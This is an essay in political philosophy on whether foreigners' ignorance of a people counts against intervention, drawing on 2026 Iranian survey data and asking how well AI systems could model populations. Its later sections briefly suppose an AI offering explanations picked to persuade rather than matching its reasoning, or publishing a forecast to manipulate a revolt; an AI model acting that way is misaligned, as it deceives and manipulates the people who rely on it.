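Even a perfect list experiment would leave the validity problem. It removes respondents' fear of being identified, but someone who supports Putin because he has never heard a critic on television will still count as a sincere supporter. Whether people support a ruler is also a separate question from whether they consent to a foreign attack.

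### Iran in 2026

In January 2026 the Iranian authorities responded to nationwide protests with mass killings and arrests. The United States and Israel then fought a 39-day war against Iran, in which Iran's Supreme Leader died. Pattison (2026), in *The Ethics of Intervention in Iran*, reported that American politicians claimed the airstrikes would let Iranians free themselves. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, called the attack a "humanitarian intervention". He was the kind of proxy Parry warns about, an exile whose views might not match those of people at home, and Parry had already given the Iranian diaspora in the United States as an example.

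Few people in Iran could have corrected him at the time, because the government shut down the internet for 88 days during the protests and the war. The most detailed evidence of their views comes from a survey that GAMAAN, a research foundation registered in the Netherlands, ran in late June, after the fighting. It reached 31,450 people in Iran through software that gets round internet censorship, almost always Psiphon. Maleki (2026), in *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War*, reports that about 38 per cent had supported foreign military intervention before the war and still did, while 27 per cent had opposed it throughout. Another 8 per cent had turned against it, and 4 per cent had come to support it. The remaining 23 per cent did not know or would not say.

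That makes slightly over 42 per cent in favour after the war and slightly under 35 per cent against. This falls short if intervention needs the explicit consent of a majority, but is enough if it needs only that no majority refuse. Whether Iranians consented therefore depends on how one counts the people who gave no answer, and their silence is hard to interpret in a country where a quarter of respondents would not say whether they had joined a protest.

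Far more people rejected the government's conduct than wanted foreigners to attack it. About 80 per cent thought it had handled the protests wrongly, and only 13 per cent chose an Islamic republic as their preferred system. *Up to one-fifth of Iranians still support hardline rulers despite war* (Al-Shalchi, 2026) gives a somewhat higher November figure for those who might still back the hardliners. When GAMAAN asked which methods would be effective in changing the country, 44 per cent chose civil protest and 30 per cent chose foreign military intervention. An outsider who assumed that people who hated the regime consented to a war would have been wrong about a large part of the population.

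Those who did favour intervention may not have favoured its outcome. The war ended with the Islamic Republic still in power, and the United States signed an agreement with it. About 68 per cent of respondents, and 81 per cent of supporters of regime change, thought this agreement did not serve the Iranian people. Someone who welcomed the bombing because she expected it to bring down the government might have refused her consent had she known that it would not. Her consent would have depended on an outcome that the interveners could not guarantee.

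It is uncertain how far these numbers can be trusted. Of the respondents, 77 per cent were men and 95 per cent lived in towns and cities. University education was also overrepresented, at 68 per cent of respondents compared with 26 per cent of the literate adults and older teenagers the survey was meant to represent. Only 8 per cent were under 30, so each of them had to count about three and a half times on average. Maleki adjusted the sample for sex, age, education, province and type of area. The adjusted sample was about as informative as a random sample of 6,211 people and, according to GAMAAN's own checks, came close to outside figures for employment, income and health insurance.

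Such adjustments cannot correct for political differences between Psiphon users who answer surveys and other people of the same age and education. According to figures Maleki cites, about 71 per cent of Iranians use tools to get round censorship. If 42 per cent of them favoured intervention but only 15 per cent of everyone else did, national support would be about 34 per cent. Maleki's margin of error of 3 percentage points does not account for such differences.

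Answers about religion suggest how large the difference might be. In face-to-face interviews for the World Values Survey in 2020, 69 per cent of Iranians called religion very important in their lives. In GAMAAN's sample 22 per cent did, although the two surveys gave similar results for family, friends and work. Iranians may exaggerate their faith to interviewers, as Kuran would expect, GAMAAN may reach unusually secular people, or Iranians may have become less religious since 2020. The first explanation would make GAMAAN's figures on the war more credible and the second would make them less so, but the comparison alone cannot show which explanation is right.

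Researchers had already drawn different pictures of Iranian opinion after an earlier twelve-day war with Israel and the United States in June 2025. CISSM (2026), a research centre at the University of Maryland, surveyed Iranians that autumn and found signs that they had rallied round the flag, including very positive views of some aspects of their government's and military's performance. GAMAAN's *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025), based on a survey at about the same time, in late September, found that 44 per cent held the Islamic Republic responsible for starting the war, while 33 per cent blamed Israel. Both results could be true, since people can blame their rulers for a war and still admire how the army fought it. But a foreign government that had read only the Maryland survey would have expected much more resistance to another attack than one that had read only GAMAAN's.

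## Does outsiders' ignorance justify a general rule against intervention?

A foreign government that had read both surveys of Iran and knew how each had found its respondents would have understood Iranian opinion better than a government that had read only one. Some outsiders judge better than others, but a general rule against intervention would bind them all, including those who had judged correctly. Its defenders must therefore explain why the mistakes of some outsiders justify restricting the rest.

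### A claim about the facts

Beitz (1979), in *Political Theory and International Relations*, treated the argument from ignorance as an extension of Mill's case against paternalism. Mill thought a person usually knows his own interests better than any government does, and Benn and Peters, like Vincent, made a similar claim about states. Beitz replied that the claim about states is empirical and may hold for some states but not others. He found such a claim highly plausible for individual adults but doubted that it was true of enough governments to support a general ban on intervention. Suppose a government run by people from the coast taxes inland herders as if they were farmers. A neighbouring state with many herders of its own may know better what the tax will do to them.

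Beitz largely agreed that intervening governments are seldom impartial, and he wrote that they are therefore unlikely to judge correctly the interests of the people they claim to be helping. Partiality is a separate defect from ignorance, though it can lead to the same mistakes.

Neither defect makes a correct judgement impossible. Beitz concluded that a state might be justified in intervening when there were good reasons to think it had judged correctly. Presumably other people must be able to check these reasons, because a partial government will find its own judgement convincing. He also suggested that an international organisation such as the United Nations might avoid the partiality of individual governments, but he warned against assuming that existing organisations are fairly constituted. The members of such an organisation might still know the country no better than anyone else.

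Beitz made the same objection to Mill's theory that people keep only the freedom they have fought for. Mill drew his evidence from Europe and exempted many other nations from his rule, and Beitz complained that Walzer, who took up the theory, offered no evidence at all. The theory also concerns only free institutions, so it gives no reason against intervening to make sure that people have enough to eat.

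But Beitz kept a principle of non-intervention for states that are just, and for states that are more likely to become just if outsiders leave them alone. Intervention in any other state must promote justice, use morally acceptable methods and not cost too much. The intervener must also have adequate information, and there must be safeguards against self-interest. Beitz thought information especially important because Western theories of justice may not suit societies with very different economies and cultures. Ignorance can therefore rule out a particular intervention, but not all interventions in advance.

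### What foreigners can see

Walzer wrote that foreigners "can form no concrete judgments" of the loyalties and resentments within a state. If he was right, no foreign government could have the information that Beitz required. According to *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, three of Walzer's four critics (Beitz, Gerald Doppelt and David Luban) published rejoinders in the same journal later in 1980.

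Luban, in *The Romance of the Nation State*, argued that Walzer had accepted a nationalist myth that hides class conflict, violence and repression. The legal philosopher Fernando Tesón (2001), in *The Liberal Case for Humanitarian Intervention*, quotes Luban's remark that a repressive government suits its subjects "the way the sole of a boot fits a human face". People's behavior may also be poor evidence that they accept their government, because after years of repression they may act much as they would if they did accept it. They pay their taxes, avoid politics and turn up for parades.

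Doppelt and the fourth critic, Richard Wasserstrom, had already complained that Walzer's theory would make any state legitimate if it controlled its own people. Walzer replied that this was right in a sense, but only about a state's standing abroad. But a foreigner who takes calm as a sign that a government fits its people is most likely to be wrong about the most efficient tyrannies.

Luban thought foreigners could sometimes know better. Mueller (2006), in *Michael Walzer on the Moral Legitimacy of States*, reports his claim that there can be clear evidence that a state does not rest on consent, with Nicaragua in 1978 as one of his examples. Luban also emphasised rights to security and subsistence, such as the rights not to be tortured and to have adequate food. Nobody can do without these, so a foreigner needs no special knowledge of a culture to see that its members are badly off without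 them. The foreigner needs to know more to tell whether they want a military intervention, or whether it would leave them with more to eat.

In an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book, Beitz denied that foreigners can never judge whether a government fits its people. He mentioned the communist governments of eastern Europe and the authoritarian regimes of Latin America in the 1960s and 1970s. Foreigners who thought the communist governments had little real support were right, but as Kuran pointed out, hardly anyone foresaw the revolutions of 1989. Foreigners may therefore know that a people rejects its government long before they can predict what the people will do about it.

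Walzer suggested that foreigners could learn something from the course of a civil war, because soldiers will not fight for long without social support. McMahan objects that the internal balance of forces may be a poor guide to what people want. Governments can collect taxes, receive aid from abroad and control what people read, and their opponents can rarely match these advantages. A small nation within a larger state may be united in wanting independence but have too few people to mount the struggle that Walzer requires as proof.

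McMahan's main example is Bosnia in the 1990s. The Serbs were a minority there and did not control the government, but weapons left behind by the Serb-dominated Yugoslav army and some support from Serbia made them far more powerful than their numbers alone would have. Walzer allows foreigners to cancel the effects of an earlier intervention, and McMahan argues that they might also be justified in cancelling other, equally arbitrary advantages. Walzer would probably reply that foreign troops are less relevant to a people's politics than any local factor. But the Serbs' stock of weapons was hardly better evidence of popular support than a foreign army would have been.

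If McMahan is right, outsiders can learn little from the fighting about what people want and must find out in some other way. In Bosnia, they could look up the size of each group in a census, but not what the group's members thought. McMahan's argument therefore weakens the case for accepting whatever outcome the local forces produce, but it does not make outsiders any better at judging which outcome people would prefer.

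### A rule for outsiders who may be wrong

The strongest defence of a general rule is that it may be right even though some outsiders judge correctly, because nobody can reliably tell which ones do. A pharmacist who refuses to sell antibiotics without a prescription turns away some customers who know what they need. But other customers are equally confident and wrong, a few are lying, and the pharmacist cannot tell them apart.

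Beitz notes that Mill argued this way about individuals. A person may misjudge his own good, but a general permission to interfere with people for their own good would do far more harm than the occasional success could justify. Walzer makes a related point about civil wars. His rule on counter-intervention ignores which side has the better cause. Without such neutrality, he writes, there would be no rules of war, "only permissions addressed to the Forces of Good". Most governments that go to war would think these permissions applied to them.

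The strength of this defence depends on how often outsiders are wrong. Suppose that 30 of 100 states lack fit, and that an outsider judges any given state correctly 80 per cent of the time. He will correctly identify 24 of the 30, but he will also misjudge 14 of the other 70. He will therefore believe that 38 states lack fit, and he will be wrong about 14 of them, or 37 per cent. The share is this high because most states do fit, which gives him more chances to conclude wrongly that a state doesn't.

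Suppose also, as before, that an intervention does 10 units of good if the outsider has judged correctly and 30 units of harm if he has judged wrongly. The table shows the results if he intervened in every state he picked.

| Accuracy | States picked | Picked wrongly | Share wrong | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38 | 14 | 37% | −180 |
| 90% | 34 | 7 | 21% | +60 |
| 95% | 32 | 3.5 | 11% | +180 |
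| 99% | 30.4 | 0.7 | 2% | +276 |

A complete ban has a net result of zero, so it is better than relying on this outsider unless he is at least 87.5 per cent accurate. At 99 per cent, the ban would prevent almost 30 good interventions to avoid less than one bad one. The case for the rule therefore weakens as outsiders become more accurate, though the real threshold would probably be higher than 87.5 per cent, because an outsider who is right about the lack of fit may still fight the war badly or install a worse government.

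The answer also depends on which states outsiders are judging. In his afterword, Beitz saw no obvious reason to presume fit in the kinds of states where outsiders would consider a benevolent intervention, and he thought the cases of Haiti, Somalia, Iraq and Bosnia gave little support to such a presumption. If 70 of 100 troubled states lack fit, an outsider with 80 per cent accuracy will judge that 62 lack it and be wrong about 6 of those, or about 10 per cent. However, somebody has to decide which states count as troubled, and a biased government may include its enemies and leave out its friends.

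An international body could reduce mistaken interventions if its members judged independently. Suppose two outsiders, each 80 per cent accurate, must agree before either may act. Of the original 100 states, they would both pick about 19 that lack fit and 3 that have it, so only about 13 per cent of their choices would be wrong. But they would leave alone about 11 of the states that lack fit, compared with 6 for a single outsider. If both relied on the same few exiles or news reports, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right.

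Nobody knows how accurate any foreign government's judgments are. An outsider who is right 80 per cent of the time may believe he is right 95 per cent of the time, and there have been too few interventions, in circumstances too different, for him to discover his error. Beitz argued that past failures may show only that interveners followed the wrong principles or misapplied the right ones. He may be right, but the next intervener could easily do the same. American officials were still badly informed about Afghanistan after many years there, which is a reason not to assume that governments' judgments are very accurate.

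A general rule therefore makes sense for outsiders who cannot show that their judgement is reliable, and at present this probably includes nearly all of them. But a rule that rests on ignorance should make an exception for an outsider who can show reliable judgement, just as the pharmacist serves a customer who brings a prescription. Defenders who want no such exception need another reason, such as the danger that other governments would abuse it.

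Some defenders of the rule would point to its impartiality. States can follow it without deciding whose politics are better, which seems ideal for outsiders who know little. Beitz denies that non-intervention is neutral in the way the presumption of innocence is. Reasonable people can accept that presumption for every criminal trial, whatever the verdict. But people who believe that no government may violate certain rights, or that God has ordained one church to rule the world, would not accept non-intervention as the most basic rule between states.

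McMahan thinks Walzer's version of the rule also favours governments in practice. Walzer seems to accept that in the early stages of a rebellion, foreigners may help an established government but not the rebels. Helping the government might defeat a legitimate movement before it could show how many people supported it.

### Ignorance about staying out

An outsider who does not understand a country cannot be sure what will happen if he leaves it alone. In the original example, the outsider with 80 per cent accuracy leaves 62 states alone, and 6 of them lack fit. Under a complete ban, he would leave alone all 30 states that lack fit. If every error counted equally, the ban would be worse, because it would produce 30 errors instead of 20. The ban has the better result only because a mistaken intervention does three times as much harm as a correct one does good.

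Staying out may also help one side. Beitz points out that if people disagree about their form of government and one party asks for foreign help, refusing can be seen as a kind of partisanship. A foreigner who does not know which party has more support does not know whether refusing helps the majority or the minority.

Tesón would reverse Walzer's presumption in cases of serious oppression. He thinks the evidence, including the interventions in Grenada, Haiti and Kosovo, suggests that victims will usually welcome outside help. But these are cases where somebody did intervene, and they may not be typical. The 2026 survey of Iranians showed that people may also condemn their government without wanting a foreign attack. Tesón himself requires interveners to make sure beforehand that they have the victims' support, so they would still have to find out what the victims want.

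Defenders of the rule can reply that acting and abstaining differ morally. Suppose a passer-by finds an injured man in the road and does not know whether the man's neck is broken. If he moves the man and this kills him, he has caused the death. If he leaves the man there and the man dies of his injuries, he has only failed to prevent the death, which most people think is less bad. So he should probably wait for an ambulance. But if a lorry is coming, he should pull the man out of the way, although he still does not know whether the man's neck is broken.

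Beitz accepts something like this reply. He writes that substantial uncertainty about whether an intervention would end the abuses would make it unjustified, even if the regime has no claim to legitimacy. Uncertainty about what would happen without an intervention does not count against staying out in the same way, since otherwise an outsider who knew nothing would have as much reason to invade as to stay out.

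In the example of the 100 states, an outsider who is 80 per cent accurate makes 14 mistaken interventions for every 24 correct ones. The ban is therefore better if a mistaken intervention is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a correct one is good. Many people who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it would accept such a ratio. At 99 per cent accuracy, a mistaken intervention would have to be more than 42 times as bad. Someone might still object that an outsider must never risk imposing a government on people who do not want it, however many others he could help, but this objection would no longer depend much on ignorance.

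Edward Song, in *Subjectivist Cosmopolitanism and the Morality of Intervention*, gives one reason to think that a mistaken intervention is especially bad. He says that his mother might have the right to make him take piano lessons, but that it would be very different if someone else's mother did, partly because he accepts his own mother's authority. Similarly, people may accept their own government's authority but not a foreign power's, even if both want to impose the same reform. Song thinks that the citizens' attitude counts against intervening even if the intervention would succeed. His reason concerns value rather than ignorance, but an outsider still has to know the citizens' attitude to apply it.

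The moral difference between acting and abstaining matters least when people are already being killed and outsiders know it. Tesón argues that everyone has a duty to rescue victims of grave injustice if they can do so without undue sacrifice, so failing to intervene can be culpable. He adds that even if outsiders stay out of a country during a genocide, international law is still broken. An intervener may break the prohibition on war, but if nobody intervenes, the killers will go on breaking the prohibition on genocide. A government that stays out can answer that it is not committing the genocide, but this is a weak excuse if it could easily have stopped the killing.

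It is also not always clear what counts as abstaining. McMahan describes the ban on supplying weapons to Bosnia's government as a non-interventionist practice. But foreign governments had to agree on the ban and enforce it, and it did the most harm to the side that already had fewer weapons.

### What censored citizens cannot see

Foreigners sometimes know things that a government has hidden from its own people. In April 1986, instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Outsiders with satellite photographs and refugees' accounts may learn of a massacre in a remote province before people in the capital do. They can also see how a policy has worked in other countries when citizens have heard only official praise of it.

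Foreigners sometimes know more than citizens about what a government is doing, which is a serious difficulty for the argument from ignorance. A defender can reply that citizens still know more about their own values. A foreigner may learn from photographs that a government is starving the north of its country, even if people in the south do not know it, but he cannot learn from them whether the southerners would want a war to stop it.

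But he could show them the photographs. In Mill's example of the risky bridge, the official should warn the man without seizing him. Broadcasting accurate news into a censored country does not coerce anyone and need not be manipulative, so a rule against intervention would allow it. Song also thinks that outsiders who respect a people's political choices may still criticise those choices and try to persuade the people to change them. If the outsiders are wrong about what people want, those people can ignore them, which they cannot do with an invading army.

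Information is of little use to people who cannot act on it. Prisoners in a death camp already know what is happening to them, and villagers who hear that soldiers are coming may have nowhere to go. Outsiders who know about the killing and can stop it cannot cite their ignorance of the country's customs as a reason to wait, although they may still have to consider how many people a rescue would kill.

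## How well could an AI know a people?

Foreign ministries judge other peoples too rarely for anyone to measure how often they are right. An AI system can answer thousands of questions about what people think and what will happen in their countries, and researchers can check the answers. In 2026 the best systems predict events about as well as the best human forecasters. The available tests suggest they are much worse at predicting what a particular person thinks.

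### One person's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to model 1,052 individuals. They interviewed each person for two hours, gave the transcript to a language model, and had it answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always repeat their own answers. In the paper's 2026 revision, the models predicted participants' answers 83 per cent as accurately as the participants repeated them. Models given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, reached 74 per cent.

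A model can score well on such a test with little information about anyone. If nine in ten people support public libraries, a model that predicts "yes" for everybody is right 90 per cent of the time.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured how much personal information adds to a language model's predictions of people's answers. They made a "digital twin" of each American participant by giving the model that person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then put new questions to the people and their twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes.

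| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question alone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 past answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 1 would mean that every twin gave exactly its person's answer. Twins built from a person's 500 answers were no more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. The 500 answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people, but it was still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

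*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared such models with a rule that ignores the person and always predicts the average answer other people gave to the same question. The rule beat the AI in all four datasets, by 1 to 3 points out of 100. In one of them, the AI was 89 per cent as accurate as people repeating their own answers, while the rule was 93 per cent as accurate.

They then looked only at how far each person's answers departed from the average. Some of this variation is chance, but when the same people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61 per cent of it persisted. Most of the lasting part was specific to individual questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but coriander less. The AI captured about a tenth of this part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58 per cent. The AI captured about a quarter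 on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1 per cent on 29 questions about other things.

Most of these predictions came from GPT-4.1 and other older models. Newer ones may do better, although replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help. An ordinary regression got two to three times as much out of the same personal records, though it had also seen other people's answers to the question, which the AI had not. The records therefore contained more about each person than the AI used.

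### What a population thinks

An intervener might reply that it needs to understand a population, not each member of it. Models predict populations better than individuals, at least for Americans. *Position* (2025), a defence of simulation as a research method, cites a test on 70 experiments with representative American samples. GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. Predicting a population's average opinion is harder. The digital twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which by Peng and colleagues' calculation is roughly as accurate as asking ten people.

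Averages also hide divisions. Suppose half of a people would welcome foreign troops and the other half would fight them. A model that predicted a lukewarm response from everyone would get the average right but fail to predict the war. Walzer's ban on invasion depends on whether substantial numbers would resist, and those are the people such a model is most likely to miss.

Real models do understate differences between people in this way. In three of Ahn and colleagues' four datasets, the simulated answers were only 49 to 63 per cent as spread out as the human ones. In the fourth, an American political survey, the spread was about right. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) describes the same problem with attitudes to retirement. When models had only demographic facts, their answers bunched near the average and missed the extremes. Adding about 175 of each person's own survey answers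 brought the simulated distribution 29 per cent closer to the real one, but some bunching remained.

Further training on human answers can restore the spread of a model's answers without making it better at predicting who thinks what. In one dataset it raised the spread from 63 to 93 per cent of the human figure, but the model then captured less than half as much as before of what was specific to each person. An official who relied on it would have estimated the amount of disagreement roughly correctly but misjudged who disagreed. Peng and colleagues also found other distortions, including stereotyping and ideological bias.

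### Other countries and languages

Most of this evidence concerns the United States, which models have plenty of material about. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared several models, some of them small, with a simple predictor based on demographic groups. The best model tied with the predictor on an American survey, but every model did 14 to 22 percentage points worse than the predictor on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries.

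*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a test of how well AI models could predict the answers of 500 participants in a German survey. The test used 183 questions whose answers the models had not seen. The models were more accurate when given a person's raw past answers than when given a written summary of that person's character. A foreigner who read only a country expert's summary might similarly miss useful detail.

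More favourable evidence comes from a survey in 125 countries that asked people whether they would give money to fight climate change and whether they thought others would. According to *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), a Llama model estimated what people believed about others with an average error of 7 percentage points. In most countries, however, GPT and Gemini models greatly underestimated the gap between people's own willingness and their beliefs about others. Such gaps matter to an intervener because, as Kuran argued, people who misjudge one another may put up with a government that most of them dislike.

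A model's factual answers can also change with the language of the question. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) asked models in several languages about elections and wars. In two of three rounds, Qwen3.7 Plus, a Chinese model, confirmed in Russian that Romania's 2024 presidential election had been annulled but denied it in English and Romanian. When models searched the web, Russian state or state-linked media appeared with 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English, though the models may not have used that material. The audit confirmed no meaningful differences between languages on two questions about American elections.

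Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, an optimistic essay about AI in politics, reports that models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because they had access to a lot of the party's website and very little from established newspapers or other parties. Mill's official in India made a similar mistake when he listened to the landlords because they were the ones who came to see him.

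### Forecasting political events

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots, on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the latest contest.

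ForecastBench, another test, has produced similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system ranked above them on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about unusual events. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

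An AI can forecast political events well without understanding individuals. To forecast an election, it can combine polls, past results and news reports, and its mistakes about particular voters tend to cancel out. Forecasting tournaments also need questions with clear answers that somebody will publish. Organizers can ask whether a president will leave office by June, but it would be hard to ask whether villagers regard him as a usurper. An AI may therefore predict that a government will survive without knowing whether its people accept it or merely fear it, and on Walzer's account a foreigner needs to know whether they accept it.

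### What an AI could learn in principle

AI may overcome its current weaknesses, and of the four kinds of knowledge that outsiders lack, particular facts look easiest for it to acquire. It could keep track of every alliance, debt and feud in a district, and compare what hundreds of informants say about them. But someone or something would still have to report each new marriage or killing. If every informant depends on the same militia for protection, they may all tell the same lie, however many of them the AI interviews.

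People disagree about whether an AI could acquire tacit knowledge. Those who think it could may point out that English speakers say "a big red car" rather than "a red big car", though few could state the rule, and that language models have learned it from examples. An AI with enough recordings of Parisian traffic might similarly learn which rules drivers ignore, without being told.

Sceptics can answer that much practical skill leaves no record. Scott's harbour pilot responds to the feel of the boat, and Autesserre had to live among peacebuilders to notice habits they never mentioned. Some skills also depend on who is using them. An elder may settle a feud because both families trust him, and an AI that gave the same advice might be ignored. That is a weaker objection to the AI's knowledge, since an adviser could know that the elder will succeed without being able to take his place. Where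 a skill leaves records, an AI could probably learn enough to predict what skilled people will do. If a skill leaves no records, the AI would need sensors, or years of contact with the people who have it.

The meaning of a practice is even harder to learn. An AI can study what members of a community write to one another, as well as what they tell foreign interviewers, and can ask members to correct its explanations. In Taylor's Japanese village, it might notice that villagers described outvoting a neighbour as a failure, and warn the foreigner not to hold a ballot.

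Taylor's argument nevertheless suggests a limit to how well an AI could know the villagers, because two interpretations may fit everything they have said and done. One reader may see their unanimity as real agreement, while another sees poor families giving way. More text may not settle which is right, and the villagers themselves may disagree. The difference matters to an intervener that wants to know whether the villagers consent.

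If a people has not yet made up its mind, an AI could only forecast the decision. Forecasters already attempt something similar. In Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), political scientists rated American democracy 60 out of 100 in July. Human forecasters on Metaculus expected the rating to be 51 by the end of the year, while two AI forecasters each expected 56. The political scientists had not yet formed their year-end opinions, and they could read the forecasts before they did.

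Publishing a forecast can change the behaviour it predicts. In Kuran's model, before the official's insult, the ten people's thresholds for joining a protest were 0 for the first, 20 to 80 per cent for the next eight and 100 per cent for the last. If they all believe a forecast that one in ten will protest, only the first person will. If they all believe a forecast that nine in ten will protest, everyone except the last person will, so either forecast would come true. Even an AI that knew every threshold could not tell what these people would do without knowing which forecast they would hear. If it published the second forecast to bring down the government, it would be intervening by manipulation, even though the forecast was correct.

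### The price of the knowledge

Information is likely to be scarcest in the places where foreigners consider intervening. People without electricity or schooling write little that a model can learn from, and those living under censorship stick to what is safe to say. During Iran's internet shutdown, an AI would have lost much of its new evidence of Iranian opinion just as foreign governments were claiming to act for Iranians.

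An AI could try to fill such gaps from what it knows about similar people. The experiments with digital twins suggest that this works poorly, because a person's own earlier answer to a question reveals far more than hundreds of his answers to other questions. A researcher in a free country can ask him, but in a dictatorship an honest answer could put him in prison, so an outsider might have to read his messages or listen to his calls to learn his private opinion.

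This sort of surveillance is not intervention as McMahan defines it, since its aim is to learn about a country and not to change it. It may still wrong the people it covers, who have not agreed to it. A secret file on their opinions that let a foreigner predict a revolution would also let their government's secret police prevent it. In the example of the ten people, the revolt depended on the second person, whom the official had insulted. Anyone with the file would know that arresting her would leave one protester among the other nine, too few to bring in anyone else.

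Open surveillance would make the evidence worse, because people who know a machine is listening have another reason to hide what they think. Hidden surveillance avoids this problem but gives people no chance to object.

Park, whose team interviewed the 1,052 people, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that a simulated person is a kind of self-portrait and should be under the control of the person it portrays. His team restricted access to the models and kept a log so that participants could see how others used their models. These are sensible protections for volunteers, but a foreign power could hardly offer them to millions of people living under a hostile dictator. If those people were free enough to agree to be modelled and to inspect the logs, it could ask them directly whether they wanted help.

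An intervener could reduce the intrusion by collecting only group totals, as the list experiments in Russia did. Totals may be enough to show how many people want foreign help, but they would not show who would start a revolt, or whether a particular person supported the regime out of conviction or fear.

### Could the people check what the AI claims?

Mill and Walzer worried about foreigners who knew too little about a people. With a very well-informed AI, the problem would instead be that the people could not judge what it said about them. A herder could tell whether it described his own views correctly, but not whether most fishermen on the coast would accept a federation, as it claimed. He would be in a worse position if it told him that he would want an invasion were it not for years of propaganda, because it could treat his denial as further evidence of the propaganda.

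Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines the related case of a superintelligent AI with limited and revocable authority over some part of government. Rost assumes the AI at least tries to do its job. He argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that the usual tests of legitimacy break down when they do not.

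One such test comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Citizens must therefore be able to assess the reasons for what is done to them. Rost distinguishes two ways an AI could fail this test. Its reasoning may be opaque, because nobody has the tools to inspect it, or incomprehensible, so that people could not follow it even with full access.

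Rost illustrates opacity with COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its developer kept the method secret, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS only with warnings about its limits. The method was a simple statistical one that people could have understood if the company had published it. Better engineering or disclosure can fix opacity, but Rost thinks incomprehensibility would require a new theory of what makes authority legitimate. He expects a superintelligent AI to be incomprehensible because its advantage would come from kinds of thinking that humans cannot do.

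This may be too pessimistic when the claim is about a people's own values. Suppose an AI concludes from millions of conversations that herders oppose a land law because they fear losing their winter pasture. Nobody could retrace the analysis, but the herders could understand the reason and say whether it is theirs. The difficulty returns when the AI has to weigh the fears of thirty groups against one another and predict how they would all react to a foreign army. It could offer a simple explanation, but nobody could tell whether that explanation matched its actual reasoning or was chosen as the one most likely to persuade them.

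Perhaps people do not need to follow the AI's reasoning if its record is good enough. Airport staff cannot follow how a dog detects explosives, but they can check whether it was right by opening the suitcase. Rost thinks the best support for this reply comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, citizens only have to be able to judge the AI's results, as legislators judge a central bank by checking whether inflation has stayed near the target.

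A forecasting record could provide this kind of evidence and need not be very long. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time has only about a 7 per cent chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 independent predictions right. The AI could seal its forecasts until after the event so that they influenced nobody, but then people could not challenge a forecast before someone acted on it.

Rost gives two reasons why an AI's record becomes less useful as the AI becomes more capable. Its actions change the country, so it is hard to know what would have happened without them. It may also predict how people will measure its success and influence the measurements. Even without that influence, people may choose a poor measure, and he fears that only the AI could tell. The digital twins show that a poor measure can mislead people about much simpler systems too, since their high accuracy concealed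 how little they captured about individuals. But human researchers discovered this with a simple comparison, which was possible because real people had answered the same questions.

The claims that matter most to an intervener may be impossible to check. If an AI predicts that a people would welcome an invasion and nobody invades, the prediction is never tested. If somebody does invade, what people say afterwards will partly reflect the invasion and who won. The AI's record on elections and protests is some evidence that it understands the country, but whether people would welcome an invasion is a different question.

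The record may also come from conditions that no one had a reason to manipulate. In an experiment described by Free Systems, an AI matched professional advisers quite well when it recommended how to vote on shareholder proposals, but small changes in wording could easily reverse its recommendations. Exiles who wanted an invasion, or a government that feared one, would have a strong reason to look for wordings that produced the answer they wanted.

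Rost suggests confining a superintelligent authority to matters where people can judge it by its results. Forecasts of harvests or election turnout would qualify. But a claim that people will be glad in twenty years that a foreign army came could not be checked until long after the army had arrived.

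## Which objections would remain if an AI knew everything about a people?

Suppose the Swedish government has an AI that knows every fact about another people. It knows what each of them wants and fears, what their grandparents did in the last civil war, and how they would react to anything Sweden might do. The government knows that it answers questions truthfully. But if the people have not yet decided whether to become a republic, the AI can say only what they would decide in various circumstances.

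Everything else stays the same, including Sweden's interests and weapons. The AI knows only facts about the people, not how much those facts ought to count. If an objection to intervening disappears in this case, it depended on ignorance.

### The Swedish chemical

Walzer invented a similar case in 1980. Revolutionaries in a country he calls Algeria take power and promise a secular democracy with equal rights. Their struggles with one another instead produce a military dictatorship and religious "republic", which represses people brutally and puts women back under the authority of men. The regime nevertheless has deep roots in Algerian history and religion. Sweden has a chemical that, added to the water supply, would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat. They would lose their old political and religious culture without missing it, and gain the knowledge, ability and will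 to build a state that respects everyone's rights.

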